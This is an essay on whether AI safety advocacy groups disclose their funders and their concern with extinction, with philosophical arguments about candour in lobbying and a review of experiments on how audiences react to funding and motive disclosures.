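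Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, compiled from tax filings, records $13 million in grants to CAIS in 2023 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $9.2 million of it, about 71%, all in 2023. OpenAI's non-profit gave $333,333 in 2024, the year CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 and OpenAI opposed it, so the gift evidently didn't buy CAIS's support on the bill. If Grantable has read the filings correctly, listing the OpenAI grant on a donor page would have helped CAIS answer critics who say one donor controls it.

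ControlAI discloses its aims much more fully than its funding. Its *About Us* page states that "humanity's extinction is possible" and that superintelligence would risk it. Its *2025 Impact report* opens by giving averting extinction as the group's purpose, and says its staff have briefed more than 200 parliamentarians on the danger "without mincing words". Both documents make the group's aim clear, unlike its summary of the deepfakes campaign. But the *About Us* page names no donors. ControlAI's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Bundestag (2026), lists donations as its main source of funds. The entry reports no spending on lobbying from February to December 2025, probably because the register covers lobbying in Germany.

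Encode discloses its funders better than its aims. Its donation page names its AI risk donors but does not explain what they care about. CAIS and the Future of Life Institute have made their concern with extinction public, whether or not their home pages mention it. In 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the institute's petition against superintelligence also mentions extinction.

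ControlAI and Irreplaceable state the concern most plainly on their main pages, but name no donors there. With eleven organisations and so many gaps, that may be chance. It could also be because these groups seek a mass audience, and a frightening message may help them recruit while a short list of rich donors may not.

Every policy in the table concerns money coming into the organisation. CFG's *Funding principles*, for instance, rule out "primary funding from governments or corporations" and any money from political parties. A legislator could not learn from these policies whether the advocate they are meeting owns shares in Anthropic or is married to someone who does. Medical authors have to declare their own shares, and PRSA members have to declare any they own in a client's company. Holden Karnofsky habitually mentioned his wife's position at the start of meetings, which went further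 than anything the eleven organisations are known to require of their staff.

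## Is it deceptive to argue for a measure without stating a further aim?

The Public Relations Society of America condemns misleading descriptions of goals, but an advocate can describe one goal accurately and leave out another. Critics of ControlAI's deepfakes campaign and Utah's HB 286 call such an omission deceptive, while many campaigners would call it ordinary politics. Either may be right, depending on whether the advocate thinks the stated reason is enough to justify the measure and on what the audience comes to believe.

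### Lying, misleading and withholding

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. Misleading is broader, because a speaker can knowingly create a false belief using only true statements. Withholding a fact is often harmless. A man selling his car needn't mention his divorce, but if he doesn't mention that the brakes fail, his silence misleads the buyer, who will assume they work.

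In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), Micah Schwartzman, a law professor writing about judges, illustrates the difference between sincerity and candour with an old story about St Athanasius. The saint was rowing on a river when his persecutors came rowing the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past them. Schwartzman counts him as sincere because he believed what he said, but Athanasius wasn't candid. Schwartzman notes that people use "candour" to mean either giving enough information to avoid knowingly misleading anyone or disclosing everything relevant.

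Critics of AI safety advocates rarely accuse them of lying outright about their aims. They say the advocates owed their audience candour, usually without saying which kind. The weaker kind is reasonable to ask of anyone. In *Political deception*, an essay on British politics, Newey points out that democracy gains little from defining lying narrowly and then complaining about politicians whose statements fall just short of the definition.

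### One bill, three situations

Suppose a group called the Clear Picture Project gets most of its money from a foundation that works to prevent human extinction from AI. The group supports a bill with two clauses. The first makes it a crime to share a sexual deepfake of a real person without consent. The second requires a state licence for any company that trains an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and lets officials withdraw the licence if the company's products keep producing such deepfakes. The project's director tells a committee that victims need both clauses, and she doesn't mention extinction.

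In the first situation, she believes that deepfakes are reason enough for the licence. Say she scores its cost to companies and their customers at 10 and its benefit to victims at 12. She also hopes it will lead to controls on dangerous models, which she scores at 6, but she would support the licence even if it did not. The committee will correctly assume that she thinks the harm to victims justifies the licence. She has withheld a reason, but she has not misled anyone about the reason she gave.

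Schwartzman describes a judge in the same position. The judge sees two reasons for a ruling and thinks either would be enough. His two colleagues accept only the one he likes less, so he bases the court's opinion on that one and leaves out the other. Schwartzman thinks nobody can complain about this, because the judge has given the parties a reason that he believes justifies the decision.

The director would be lying, however, if a committee member asked whether the project had any other reason for wanting the licence and she said no. If she described the project as a child-protection charity with no wider interests, she would mislead the committee about the organisation, though not about the bill.

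In the second situation, the bill and her testimony are the same, but she scores the good for victims at only 7, which is less than the cost. She supports the licence because the 6 points for controlling dangerous models bring the total to 13. Everything she says about the victims may be true, but when she tells the committee that victims need the licence, she implies that she thinks it is worth having for their sake alone, and she doesn't. Schwartzman's rule for judges would forbid this, because a judge must give at least one reason he believes is sufficient and must not present as his own any reason he believes is insufficient. The director could meet that standard by saying that deepfakes are part of her case and then giving the rest of it.

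*Motive Matters*, an essay on liberalism and insincerity, tests a person's stated reasons by asking whether the person would hold the same position without the hidden motive. Its example is someone who opposes affirmative action out of dislike for black people, and who would oppose it less or not at all without that dislike. Fear of extinction is a far more respectable motive, but the same test distinguishes the director's first situation from her second.

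In the second situation she is also tempted to exaggerate, because she thinks deepfakes are worth 7 and has to persuade the committee that they are worth more than 10. One critic of ControlAI in the February forum dispute objected to campaigns on present harms partly for this reason, saying they often lead people into rather dishonest scaremongering.

In the third situation, the licensing clause instead covers only very large models that write text and computer code and can't produce images, so it does nothing for deepfake victims. Officials may refuse a licence unless the company proves that it can shut the model down. If the director still tells the committee that victims need both clauses, she is saying something she knows is false. If she calls the whole thing "the deepfake bill" and talks only about the victims, she tells no lie, but members who trust her description will vote for a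 licensing system they have never considered.

The charge of deception is therefore weakest when the director believes deepfakes alone justify the measure, because the committee just doesn't know about her further aim. If she doesn't believe that, the committee is mistaken about her judgment, which it may be relying on. If a clause serves only her unstated aim, members misunderstand the law they are making.

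The worst case is also the easiest to catch, because the text of a bill is public. Any member can ask what a clause on code-writing models does for deepfake victims. Drafters can avoid the problem by labelling the parts of a bill honestly, as HB 286 did when it put its duties on catastrophic risks under a heading that identified them. But no document shows whether the director would score the victims' benefit at 12 or at 7. She may not know herself, since someone very worried about extinction can easily persuade herself that deepfakes justify whatever she already wanted. Schwartzman treats people who are mistaken about their own beliefs as sincere, so on his account she would be sincere even if she had deceived herself.

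Outsiders can still learn about an advocate's aims from how she bargains. If the sponsor offers to drop the licence and pass only the criminal penalties, an advocate who cares about deepfakes should keep working for the bill, because victims would still gain a good deal. If she loses interest, that is fairly good evidence that she had another aim. It isn't conclusive, because she might sincerely think that criminal penalties don't work without pressure on the companies.

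### Does it matter who is arguing?

Many people would reject any duty to declare aims because an argument's merits don't depend on who makes it. Schwartzman quotes Martin Golding's version of this view, that whether a ruling is justified depends on how well the judge has reasoned, not on the judge's sincerity. Similarly, if licensing would reduce deepfakes at a reasonable cost, it would do so whatever the director hopes will happen next.

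Judging a bill on its merits also protects advocates from lazy attacks on their motives. Opponents who know that the director fears extinction may talk about her fears instead of the bill, and a legislator who rejects good evidence on deepfakes because of who presents it is making a mistake. Some people who ask campaigners to declare their aims only want to change the subject.

But the argument works best for claims the listeners can check. A committee with eleven bills to consider can't check how often deepfake tools come from licensed companies, or whether the threat of losing a licence would change how those companies behave, so its members rely partly on the director's judgment. If she privately thinks the benefit to deepfake victims doesn't justify the licence, they are relying on a judgment she hasn't made.

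Schwartzman gives Golding two answers: people are more likely to offer good reasons when they believe the reasons themselves, and nobody can test the real grounds for a decision if the person making it doesn't state them. The second answer matters more for AI risk. In the second situation, the director supports the licence because she thinks that very powerful models could escape human control and that a state licence would help to prevent it. If she said so, a member might point out that companies could train their models in the next state. She may be wrong that the licence would reduce the risk she cares about most, and she won't find that out from a hearing about deepfakes.

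The merits argument doesn't help her in the third situation, because members can't weigh a clause on its merits if they don't know what it is for.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Laws usually pass with support from people who want them for different reasons. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases in which people accept a particular decision without agreeing on the principles behind it. Two judges, for example, can rule for the same side while disagreeing about what the law is ultimately for. Sunstein thought silence about deep principles could be useful because it reduces conflict and saves time.

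Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They described a loose divide between people who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who worry about much more capable future systems. They argued that both groups would have more influence on governments if they acted together, and that they could do so without settling their differences. Such an agreement makes sense when the underlying disagreement looks hard to resolve soon and there is an urgent practical problem to deal with. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible.

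They suggest four areas where this might work:

- **Publishing AI research.** Scientists could adopt more cautious norms for work that people might misuse. Some would do it to protect vulnerable groups or prevent crime, and others because they worry about the open development of advanced systems.
- **Military AI.** Activists and lawyers with both outlooks, including the Future of Life Institute, had already worked together for years on international limits.
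- **Disinformation.** Both groups have reason to want a public that can tell what is true.
- **Manipulation and surveillance.** People may want limits on these to protect privacy now, or to stop one generation from locking in its values for good.

A deepfake law would fit easily into the third area. On this view, a victims' group and the Clear Picture Project can campaign for the same bill without agreeing about extinction. That is a good answer to critics who find it suspicious when groups with different concerns work together. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier reach a similar conclusion about laws in general. According to Zoffoli's *The Role of Public Reason's Principle of Sincerity*, they hold that every citizen needs some conclusive reason to accept a law, but it needn't be the same reason for everyone.

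None of this shows that partners may hide their reasons from each other. Stix and Maas recommend that groups set aside differences that are already well known. Two people who have argued about extinction and agreed to drop the subject have an incompletely theorised agreement, but there would be no such agreement if one of them had never heard that the other was worried about extinction.

Stix and Maas also acknowledge that an agreement reached too early can cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. In the invented case, the victims' group might have wanted a law requiring websites to take images down within a day. If the group had known that the project wanted licensing mainly for another reason, it could have asked whether licensing was the best way to help victims. It accepted the clause because it thought its partner had already answered that question.

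### Arguing from other people's beliefs

In *Public Reason Revisited*, the philosopher John Rawls (1997) considered democracies whose citizens will never agree about religion or philosophy. He argued that when basic political questions are at stake, these citizens owe each other reasons that the others could reasonably accept. He called this way of arguing public reason.

This seems at first to help the director. She talks about privacy and abuse, which everyone on the committee cares about, and says nothing about her foundation's philosophy. Rawls discusses a similar case from the 1780s, when Patrick Henry wanted Virginia to establish the Anglican Church. Henry argued that Christian knowledge improved people's morals and kept the peace, and doesn't seem to have argued that it was good in itself. James Madison replied largely on the same ground, saying that an orderly society didn't need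 an established church and that colonies without one, such as Pennsylvania, had prospered. Each could judge the other's argument without sharing his religious views.

But Rawls held that people use political power properly only when they "sincerely believe" that the reasons they would offer are sufficient, so not every widely acceptable reason would do. A director who scores deepfakes at 12 could meet this condition, but one who scores them at 7 could not.

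Rawls also considered arguing from beliefs the speaker doesn't share, which he called reasoning from conjecture. For example, a secular person might use a Christian's own beliefs to show that Christians can support religious freedom. Rawls allowed this if it was "sincere and not manipulative", which required the speaker to explain openly what they were doing and say that they didn't hold those beliefs.

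The director in the second situation could follow this rule. She could tell the committee, "Many of you think that deepfakes are reason enough for a licence. We don't quite agree, but we support one because we're also worried that companies will lose control of very powerful AI." Few lobbyists talk like this, and it might lose her votes, but members would know how much her support counts as evidence about deepfakes.

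Some philosophers think that even an open argument of this kind is insincere. Zoffoli sets out Jonathan Quong's objection using two citizens, Andy and Bea. Andy supports a law for his own reason, and tells Bea that one of her beliefs, which he rejects, is a good reason for her to support it too. Quong asks how Andy can sincerely recommend a reason he thinks is bad. Gaus replies that people start from different beliefs, so Andy can think Bea is reasoning well from hers even if he thinks one of them is false. Zoffoli concludes that writers on public reason have overrated sincerity, which is desirable but not strictly required. Schwartzman, who defends sincerity, has also defended reasoning from conjecture against the charge that it is insincere.

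Gaus's reply seems right for the director, as long as she respects the view she is appealing to. Someone can reasonably think deepfakes justify licensing, so she can honestly say the bill makes sense on that view. If she thought the committee's view was a panic and encouraged it because it was useful, she would be manipulating the members even if all her facts were correct.

Rawls's theory also has limits that help campaigners. The duty he describes is moral, because he thought a legal one would be incompatible with free speech. It applies to judges, officials, candidates and their campaign managers, but not to civil society or the media. He would therefore expect more from the representative who sponsors the bill than from the director. The sponsor can meet that expectation only if the director has told them about the project's further aim, though she need not have told anyone else.

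Schwartzman's rule has a similar limit, because he derives it from judges' power over the people whose cases they decide, and campaigners have no such power. He also thinks that a judge who discloses everything relevant does more than duty requires, and that so much openness can cause needless hostility. *Micah J. Schwartzman*, a profile of his work, shows that he has since extended the demand for sincerity to citizens and public officials. He argues, among other things, that if people expect insincere reasons from one another, public debate loses most of its value as a way of finding good answers.

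Nearly everyone would accept preventing mass death as a reason for a law if they thought the danger was real, so campaigners can't excuse silence about extinction by calling their concern a private belief that others couldn't accept. Some effective altruists also believe that future generations count for as much as people alive today, which is closer to the religious and philosophical doctrines Rawls had in mind. An advocate could reasonably leave that belief out and still say that she is worried about AI killing people.

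### What partners will face next

The committee votes on the bill once, but the project's coalition partners may have to deal with the consequences afterwards. Stix and Maas warn that incompletely theorised agreements can be brittle, because the parties may not know which future question will end their agreement.

Suppose the bill passes in its first form, with a licence that officials can withdraw over abusive images, and the state sets up an office to run the scheme. Two years later the project asks the legislature to let the same office cap the size of new models. The victims' group helped to create the office and has its name on the original campaign, but some of its members may like AI tools, and some of its donors may work for the companies. If the group had known what the project wanted next, it could have asked for the bill to limit the office to abusive images, but it had no reason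 to ask because it didn't know.

The group was entitled to know this even if the director sincerely believed that deepfakes justified the licence. Her sincerity matters most to people who are deciding whether to trust her judgment on the bill. Partners are also lending her their names, so they need to know what she may do with the result. A committee member might want to know too, since legislators often worry about precedents, but a member can vote against the cap later, while the group can't take back its help in creating the office.

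Rawls writes that Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries tolerated each other only as a truce, and that either side would have imposed its own faith if it had won. A coalition of that kind lasts until one member is strong enough to do without the rest. Rawls thought that people who doubt each other's commitment to shared principles should explain their deeper beliefs and show how those beliefs support the principles. The abolitionists and the civil rights movement did much the same when they were open about their religious motives while arguing for constitutional values that other people shared.

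One sentence telling partners what the project will probably ask for next would usually be enough disclosure. Campaigners don't have to send them every strategy paper, and the partners have further aims of their own.

### Is silence about extinction itself dishonest?

Some safety advocates hold a stricter standard. The ControlAI campaigner in the February dispute argued that people in AI policy who fear extinction are dishonest if they don't say so, even if staying silent works better. The campaigner applied the same standard to the UK's AI Security Institute, arguing that if its staff care mainly about extinction, its report on AI trends should mention the danger.

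A standard that treats all silence as deceptive is too broad. A government institute publishes findings on behalf of the state, and readers of its report on trends don't assume that it lists everything the staff fear. The omission would matter more if those fears determined what the staff measured. Similarly, someone who worries about extinction can advise a school on chatbots without mentioning that worry, because the school won't draw a false conclusion from the silence.

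The standard makes more sense for a campaign that asks people to support a law. An audience that hears only about deepfakes will assume that deepfakes are why the group exists. The stronger the group's concern with extinction, the more mistaken that assumption is. Leaving out the precedent does little to mislead people if the Clear Picture Project's main purpose is to stop deepfakes, but if its deepfake campaign is one of several routes to a law on superintelligence, the audience has misunderstood the group's purpose.

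An advocate who says openly that extinction is her main concern no longer needs deepfakes to justify the whole law. She therefore has less reason to leave things out, which worried the campaigner, or to exaggerate, which worried critics of the deepfakes campaign.

The practical reply is that an advocate who leads with extinction may lose the audience. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab published some evidence for this, a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The researchers scored each harm by how willing it made people to act. Environmental harms scored highest, at 100, and human extinction lowest, at 14. A campaigner who wants petition signatures has good reason to take this into account.

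The trial is much better evidence about what to lead with than about whether to mention extinction at all. Participants read about extinction as a separate subject, and nobody tested a speaker who spends five minutes on deepfakes and then adds a sentence about her wider concern. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. Mentioning extinction therefore needn't distract an audience from the victims of deepfakes. Lawmakers may also react differently from the public, as ControlAI's success in recruiting British legislators suggests.

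Even if honesty loses support, that loss doesn't excuse silence equally in every case. If the director believes that deepfakes justify the licence, members who drop the bill after hearing about extinction may be making the mistake described in the merits argument, and she has some reason not to encourage it. If she thinks deepfakes aren't enough, she would be keeping members' votes by hiding the reason she finds decisive. If the clause covers only models that write code, she can't appeal to deepfake victims at all, and members who turn against the clause once they know its purpose are judging the clause itself.

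## How do audiences react when funders and motives are disclosed?

An advocate who tells a committee about her funder or further aim may lose votes. Many AI campaigners assume so, but no published experiment, including any from 2025 or 2026, appears to have tested this by showing people a message about AI with and without the funder's name, or with and without the advocate's further aim. The two trials of AI messages discussed in the previous section tested descriptions of the dangers, not information about the speaker.

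Researchers have made similar comparisons on other subjects, including drug trials, climate policy and campaign advertising. Participants in most of these experiments could hardly miss the disclosure, so the results apply to active disclosure, not to a funder's name on a website.

### Advisers with a stake

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) made the best-known case against relying on disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, where they argued that disclosure can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes their experiment and a follow-up in full.

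The first experiment used 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses, but saw each jar for only about ten seconds. Others acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely and each sent a guesser a suggested value. In one group, advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the guess was too high, and in one of these a note in large type under the suggestion told the guesser about this incentive.

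The follow-up had 261 participants and used the sale prices of four real houses near the campus. Advisers knew the houses' tax valuations and the recent prices of nearby houses. Each adviser kept the same partner for four rounds and, in the disclosure groups, wrote out the disclosure by hand.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, not disclosed | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
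| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coins: average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coins: guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Houses: average suggestion | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: average guess | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: guesser's earnings per round | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

On average, the jars held $18.16 and the houses had sold for about $190,000. Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their suggestions, and inflated them more when they had to disclose the conflict. (Cain's averages exclude a $4,000 jar estimate from one adviser in the disclosure group.) Guessers marked down the advice on houses by about $14,000 more when they knew of the conflict, but the advice had risen by about $19,000. Guessers who knew of the conflict earned over a third less than those who didn't.

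The coin result is less clear. The warned guessers' average, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but their individual guesses were further off, by $6.69 on average compared with $5.14 for unwarned guessers. People were warned to distrust the advice but not told by how much, and they had little information of their own. In both experiments chance could explain the difference between the average guesses with and without disclosure, so the evidence that disclosure left guessers worse off rests on their errors and earnings.

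Cain offers two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected the guesser to discount their advice and raised it to compensate, or they may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in later experiments, in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Much of the damage therefore came from speakers changing what they said. If the advisers in the house-price study had given the same advice after disclosing, their partners would probably have done better, because the advice was far too high and disclosure made them discount it more. An AI campaigner who tells a committee about her funder might also exaggerate to make up for the scepticism she expects. But the advisers earned money from their partners' mistakes, and their partners couldn't question them. A campaigner who believes AI is dangerous wants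 her audience to share a view she thinks is correct, and legislators can question her and hear from her opponents.

Cain warns against concluding that disclosure generally does harm. He expects it to help people who know how much to discount what they are told, such as experienced attorneys and managers in government agencies. A committee aide who meets lobbyists every week is probably in this group, while a parent watching a sponsored video is more like the students with the jars.

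In the house experiment, advisers who kept the same partner had a reputation to protect, but this didn't prevent the harm. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment reason to care about their reputations and still reported perverse effects. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Neither experiment closely matches the reputational pressure on a campaign group that will need the same legislators next year.

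Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these studies often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but if they are right, this matters for AI advocacy. Most of the advocates whom critics accuse of hiding an aim seem to believe what they say, and listeners find it harder to correct for a sincere bias than for a lie.

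People may still be influenced by a suggestion after being warned that it is meant to manipulate them. In an experiment that Cain and Moore had not written up when Cain finished his dissertation, 112 students estimated figures such as the US population. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. The researchers told some students that whoever suggested the numbers was trying to push their answers up, or down. Others heard that the numbers were random, or read a vague warning like those in financial documents. None of the warnings made a significant difference, and the students' answers followed the suggestions.

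### Who paid for the research?

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known experiment on research funding. In it, 269 American doctors each read three short summaries of invented trials of invented drugs, which varied in rigor. Each summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or gave no funder.

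The doctors recognised the better trials, but they trusted company-funded trials less whatever their quality. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that they were 32% less likely to prescribe a drug if a company had paid for its trial than if the summary named no funder. That figure appears to be a change in odds, so the drop in the share of doctors prescribing would be smaller. If half the doctors would have prescribed the drug with no funder named, 32% lower odds would mean that about 40% would do so with the company named. The reduction is still large, nearly as big as the 36% MDedge reported for a trial of low rather than medium rigour.

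*When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) reports that Kesselheim and his colleagues found this troubling because they thought doctors should judge a trial mainly by its methods. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* gives a reason to think the doctors were sensible. A summary can't show whether a company withheld data or hired a ghostwriter, so the funder's name may be useful information about problems readers can't see. Both arguments apply to an AI laboratory's safety tests, because an outsider can judge the published method but not the results the laboratory decided not to publish.

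The doctors also knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). Knowing that would draw anyone's attention to the funding line. Two European teams ran similar experiments without telling doctors the real purpose, and neither found a clear effect.

*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 395 Dutch psychiatrists who read a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. Those told that a company had funded the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, and the others rated it at 4.76. Chance could easily explain a gap that small. The same psychiatrists agreed strongly, at 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they did not apply that belief to the summary they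 had read. Fewer than half of the psychiatrists who opened the invitation finished the survey, so those who did may not be typical.

*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) tested summaries of 75 real company-funded trials on 354 French family doctors. The doctors' confidence was 0.2 points out of 10 higher when the summary named the funder, and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' ties to the company. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the team had designed the study to detect only large effects, and the results for the fuller disclosure are compatible with a loss of up to 1.3 points.

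Naming a commercial funder probably makes readers trust a study somewhat less when they notice the name and think about it, and often has almost no effect when they don't. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* describes an earlier experiment in the medical journal *BMJ* that fits this. Readers found an article on shingles less believable when its authors declared that they worked for a drug company.

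Disclosure can also increase trust. In Kesselheim's NEJM study, doctors had the most confidence in trials that named the NIH as funder, ahead of trials that named no funder. AI risk groups with a mix of trusted and less trusted donors might likewise gain some trust by publishing the full list.

The doctors in Kesselheim's study already knew about drug companies and their decades of scandals. Most people have never heard of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so its name alone probably wouldn't change their trust. They might react if the disclosure explained that the fund's money comes from a man who fears AI could end humanity and owns part of an AI company. Some Republican legislators may already react to the words "effective altruism" much as those doctors reacted to a drug company.

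### Scientists who take sides

Many scientists fear that campaigning will cost them the public's trust. Kotcher and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2014 with a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. They surveyed a nationally representative online sample of 1,235 Americans, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Each participant read a short biography of Wilson and one of his Facebook posts, according to The Conversation. Eos reported that the post came in six versions with different levels of advocacy. Wilson lost no credibility when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation. People became more suspicious of him only when he took a position on building nuclear power plants, which is far more controversial.

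The researchers presented their results cautiously. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, said scientists shouldn't take it as a green light to say anything without thinking about the consequences. Participants saw one post by one scientist, with no reply from an opponent. AI researchers who ask for safety tests may be in much the same situation as Wilson when he urged action. Those who call for a ban on superintelligence may be closer to his situation when he wrote about nuclear power, but nobody has tested either case.

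Wilson was open about his policy position, but the argument over AI campaigns is largely about the reasons behind a position. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing how audiences react when those reasons are disclosed. Kevin Elliott had argued three years earlier that scientists should declare their values, so he was testing whether audiences would respond well to scientists who followed his own proposal.

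The team recruited Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 494 for one experiment and 482 for another. Participants read a slide from a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence, about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics. In some versions Spence stated a priority, either economic growth or public health, and in others he stated none. In the first experiment he concluded either that BPA causes harm or that it doesn't, and in the second he recommended stronger or weaker regulation. Participants then scored him from 1 to 7 on qualities such as competence and honesty, and on how much they trusted him to stay independent and report fairly.

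Declaring a priority never significantly raised Spence's scores, even among people who shared it. In the first experiment, average trust fell by 0.89 points when he said growth was his priority and by 0.46 when he said health was. In the second, it fell by 1.05 points when he chose growth, but choosing health made no significant difference.

An AI risk advocate who declares her aim and asks for tighter rules most resembles Spence when he put health first and recommended stronger regulation. People who also put health first rated him about the same as when he declared nothing. People who put growth first rated his personal qualities 0.89 points lower. Their trust in him also fell by 0.57, but the group had only 67 people, so chance could explain that drop. Openness therefore seemed to hurt his ratings mostly among people who didn't share his priorities, and they may be the people an advocate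 most needs to persuade.

Spence lost the most trust, nearly two points, when he said he put growth first and recommended weaker regulation to people who put health first. If people react to financial interests as they do to declared priorities, industry-funded groups that oppose AI rules may lose more trust by being open about their interests than safety groups would. But the sample leaned liberal and mostly put health first, so a more conservative audience might react differently.

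Participants also cared about what Spence recommended, whatever his priorities. They trusted him 1.46 points more when he called for stronger regulation than when he called for weaker regulation, a bigger difference than either declaration made on average. When his scientific conclusion went against his declared priority, participants usually didn't rate him lower. They didn't rate him higher either, although speaking against one's own interest is good evidence of sincerity.

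Elliott and his colleagues call their results exploratory. They tested one chemical, and their sample was younger, better educated and more often male than the American public. Spence volunteered his priority, so the study did not test how people react when a critic reveals it.

### Exposed fronts and unnamed donors

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, tested what happens when someone other than the group reveals its sponsor. They recruited 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest and used three real groups that companies had funded. The National Wetlands Coalition, whose sponsors included ExxonMobil, opposed limits on developing wetlands. Citizens for Better Medicare, whose sponsors included Merck, opposed government control of drug prices. Keep America Beautiful, whose sponsors included Pepsi-Cola, opposed anti-litter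 regulation.

The experiment took four weeks. The researchers first recorded the students' opinions and assigned each student to an issue on which they already favoured government action. In the second week, some students read a general warning, headed "Beware of Groups that Seek to Mislead", that did not mention the three groups, and the others read an unrelated article. In the third week, everyone read a press release from one of the groups, and in the fourth, they read a news story that exposed the group and its sponsor.

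The press releases made students less favourable to government action and improved their opinion of the front group, while their opinion of the hidden sponsor didn't change. After the exposure, these effects disappeared and students thought worse of the sponsor. The general warning also protected students who had read it, so an audience that expects front groups may be harder to fool.

This is the best direct evidence that exposure backfires, but it lacks an important comparison group, because every student read the exposing story. Some of the front group's gains might have faded over the same week anyway, though that wouldn't explain why the sponsor's image got worse. The news stories also accused the front groups of deception, so the students may have reacted more to the accusation than to the sponsor's name.

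*Astroturfing Global Warming* (Cho et al., 2011) compared websites in the style of grassroots environmental groups with astroturf sites. People who used the astroturf sites became less certain about what causes global warming and about humans' role in it. A front group may therefore raise doubts before anyone exposes it, and those doubts can remain even if its members leave after the exposure.

Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, studied a campaign attack ad by an outside group. People who learned about the group's donors were more supportive of the attacked candidate than those who didn't, and the effect seemed to depend on how they got the information. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that attack ads by an unknown group worked better than a candidate's own, and that disclosing the group's donors removed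 the advantage.

These results apply well to the AI super PACs. An unfamiliar name such as "American Mission" probably helps a group until voters learn who pays for it. But the experiments give no reason to expect that disclosing another obscure name would have the same effect as naming a person or company that voters recognise, as when a filing traces millions of dollars only to Public First Action. The experiments also tested attacks on candidates, and people may judge donors differently when an advertisement explains a danger or calls for a law.

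### Telling early or being found out

An advocate who cares only about support has to compare how many supporters would leave if told now with how many would leave if someone else told them later, multiplied by the chance of that happening. Suppose a campaign has the support of 100 legislators. Ten would leave if the campaign told them about its funder, and 40 would leave if a newspaper did. Staying silent loses fewer supporters on average only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. If only two would leave when the campaign told them, that chance would have to be below 5%.

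The common belief that being found out does more damage than disclosing voluntarily is plausible, but these experiments haven't tested it. Elliott's and Kesselheim's teams measured the damage from disclosure and Pfau's team measured the damage from exposure, using different participants and scales. Pfau's students also never saw a version in which the front group named its own sponsor.

The negative effect of disclosure on audience reactions seems to range from none, among the French and Dutch doctors, to moderate, among Elliott's less sympathetic participants. It probably depends on whether the audience recognises the funder and shares the aim.

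The chance of exposure is harder to estimate, because undiscovered front groups don't appear in any record. But well-funded opponents are searching AI groups' filings, so a prominent campaign's chance of being exposed is probably high. A critic described the Center for AI Safety's role in Humans First in the same month that Humans First launched. At least two groups withdrew from the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition when they learned how deeply OpenAI was involved, but that figure doesn't show how many would have refused to join if they had known from the start.

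The comparison also depends on when the sponsor's name comes out. If that happens after the vote, the campaign loses nothing on that vote, as when reporters revealed Public First Action's gift to Latino Victory Fund the day after the Colorado primary. The loss comes later, when the same people need support for something else. Pfau's students gave their opinions in the same sitting in which they learned who the sponsor was, so the experiment can't show how long resentment lasts. A legislator who feels deceived over one bill may remember it for years or forget it by the next session.

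The people in these experiments were students, doctors, voters and paid survey participants, who mostly rated their opinions on a scale soon after reading something. None were legislators deciding on a bill or groups deciding whether to join a coalition. Legislators know more about lobbying and have more chances to ask questions, and a coalition partner risks its own reputation. Either might react more strongly than a participant reading about BPA, or might not care because they expect everyone to have a sponsor.

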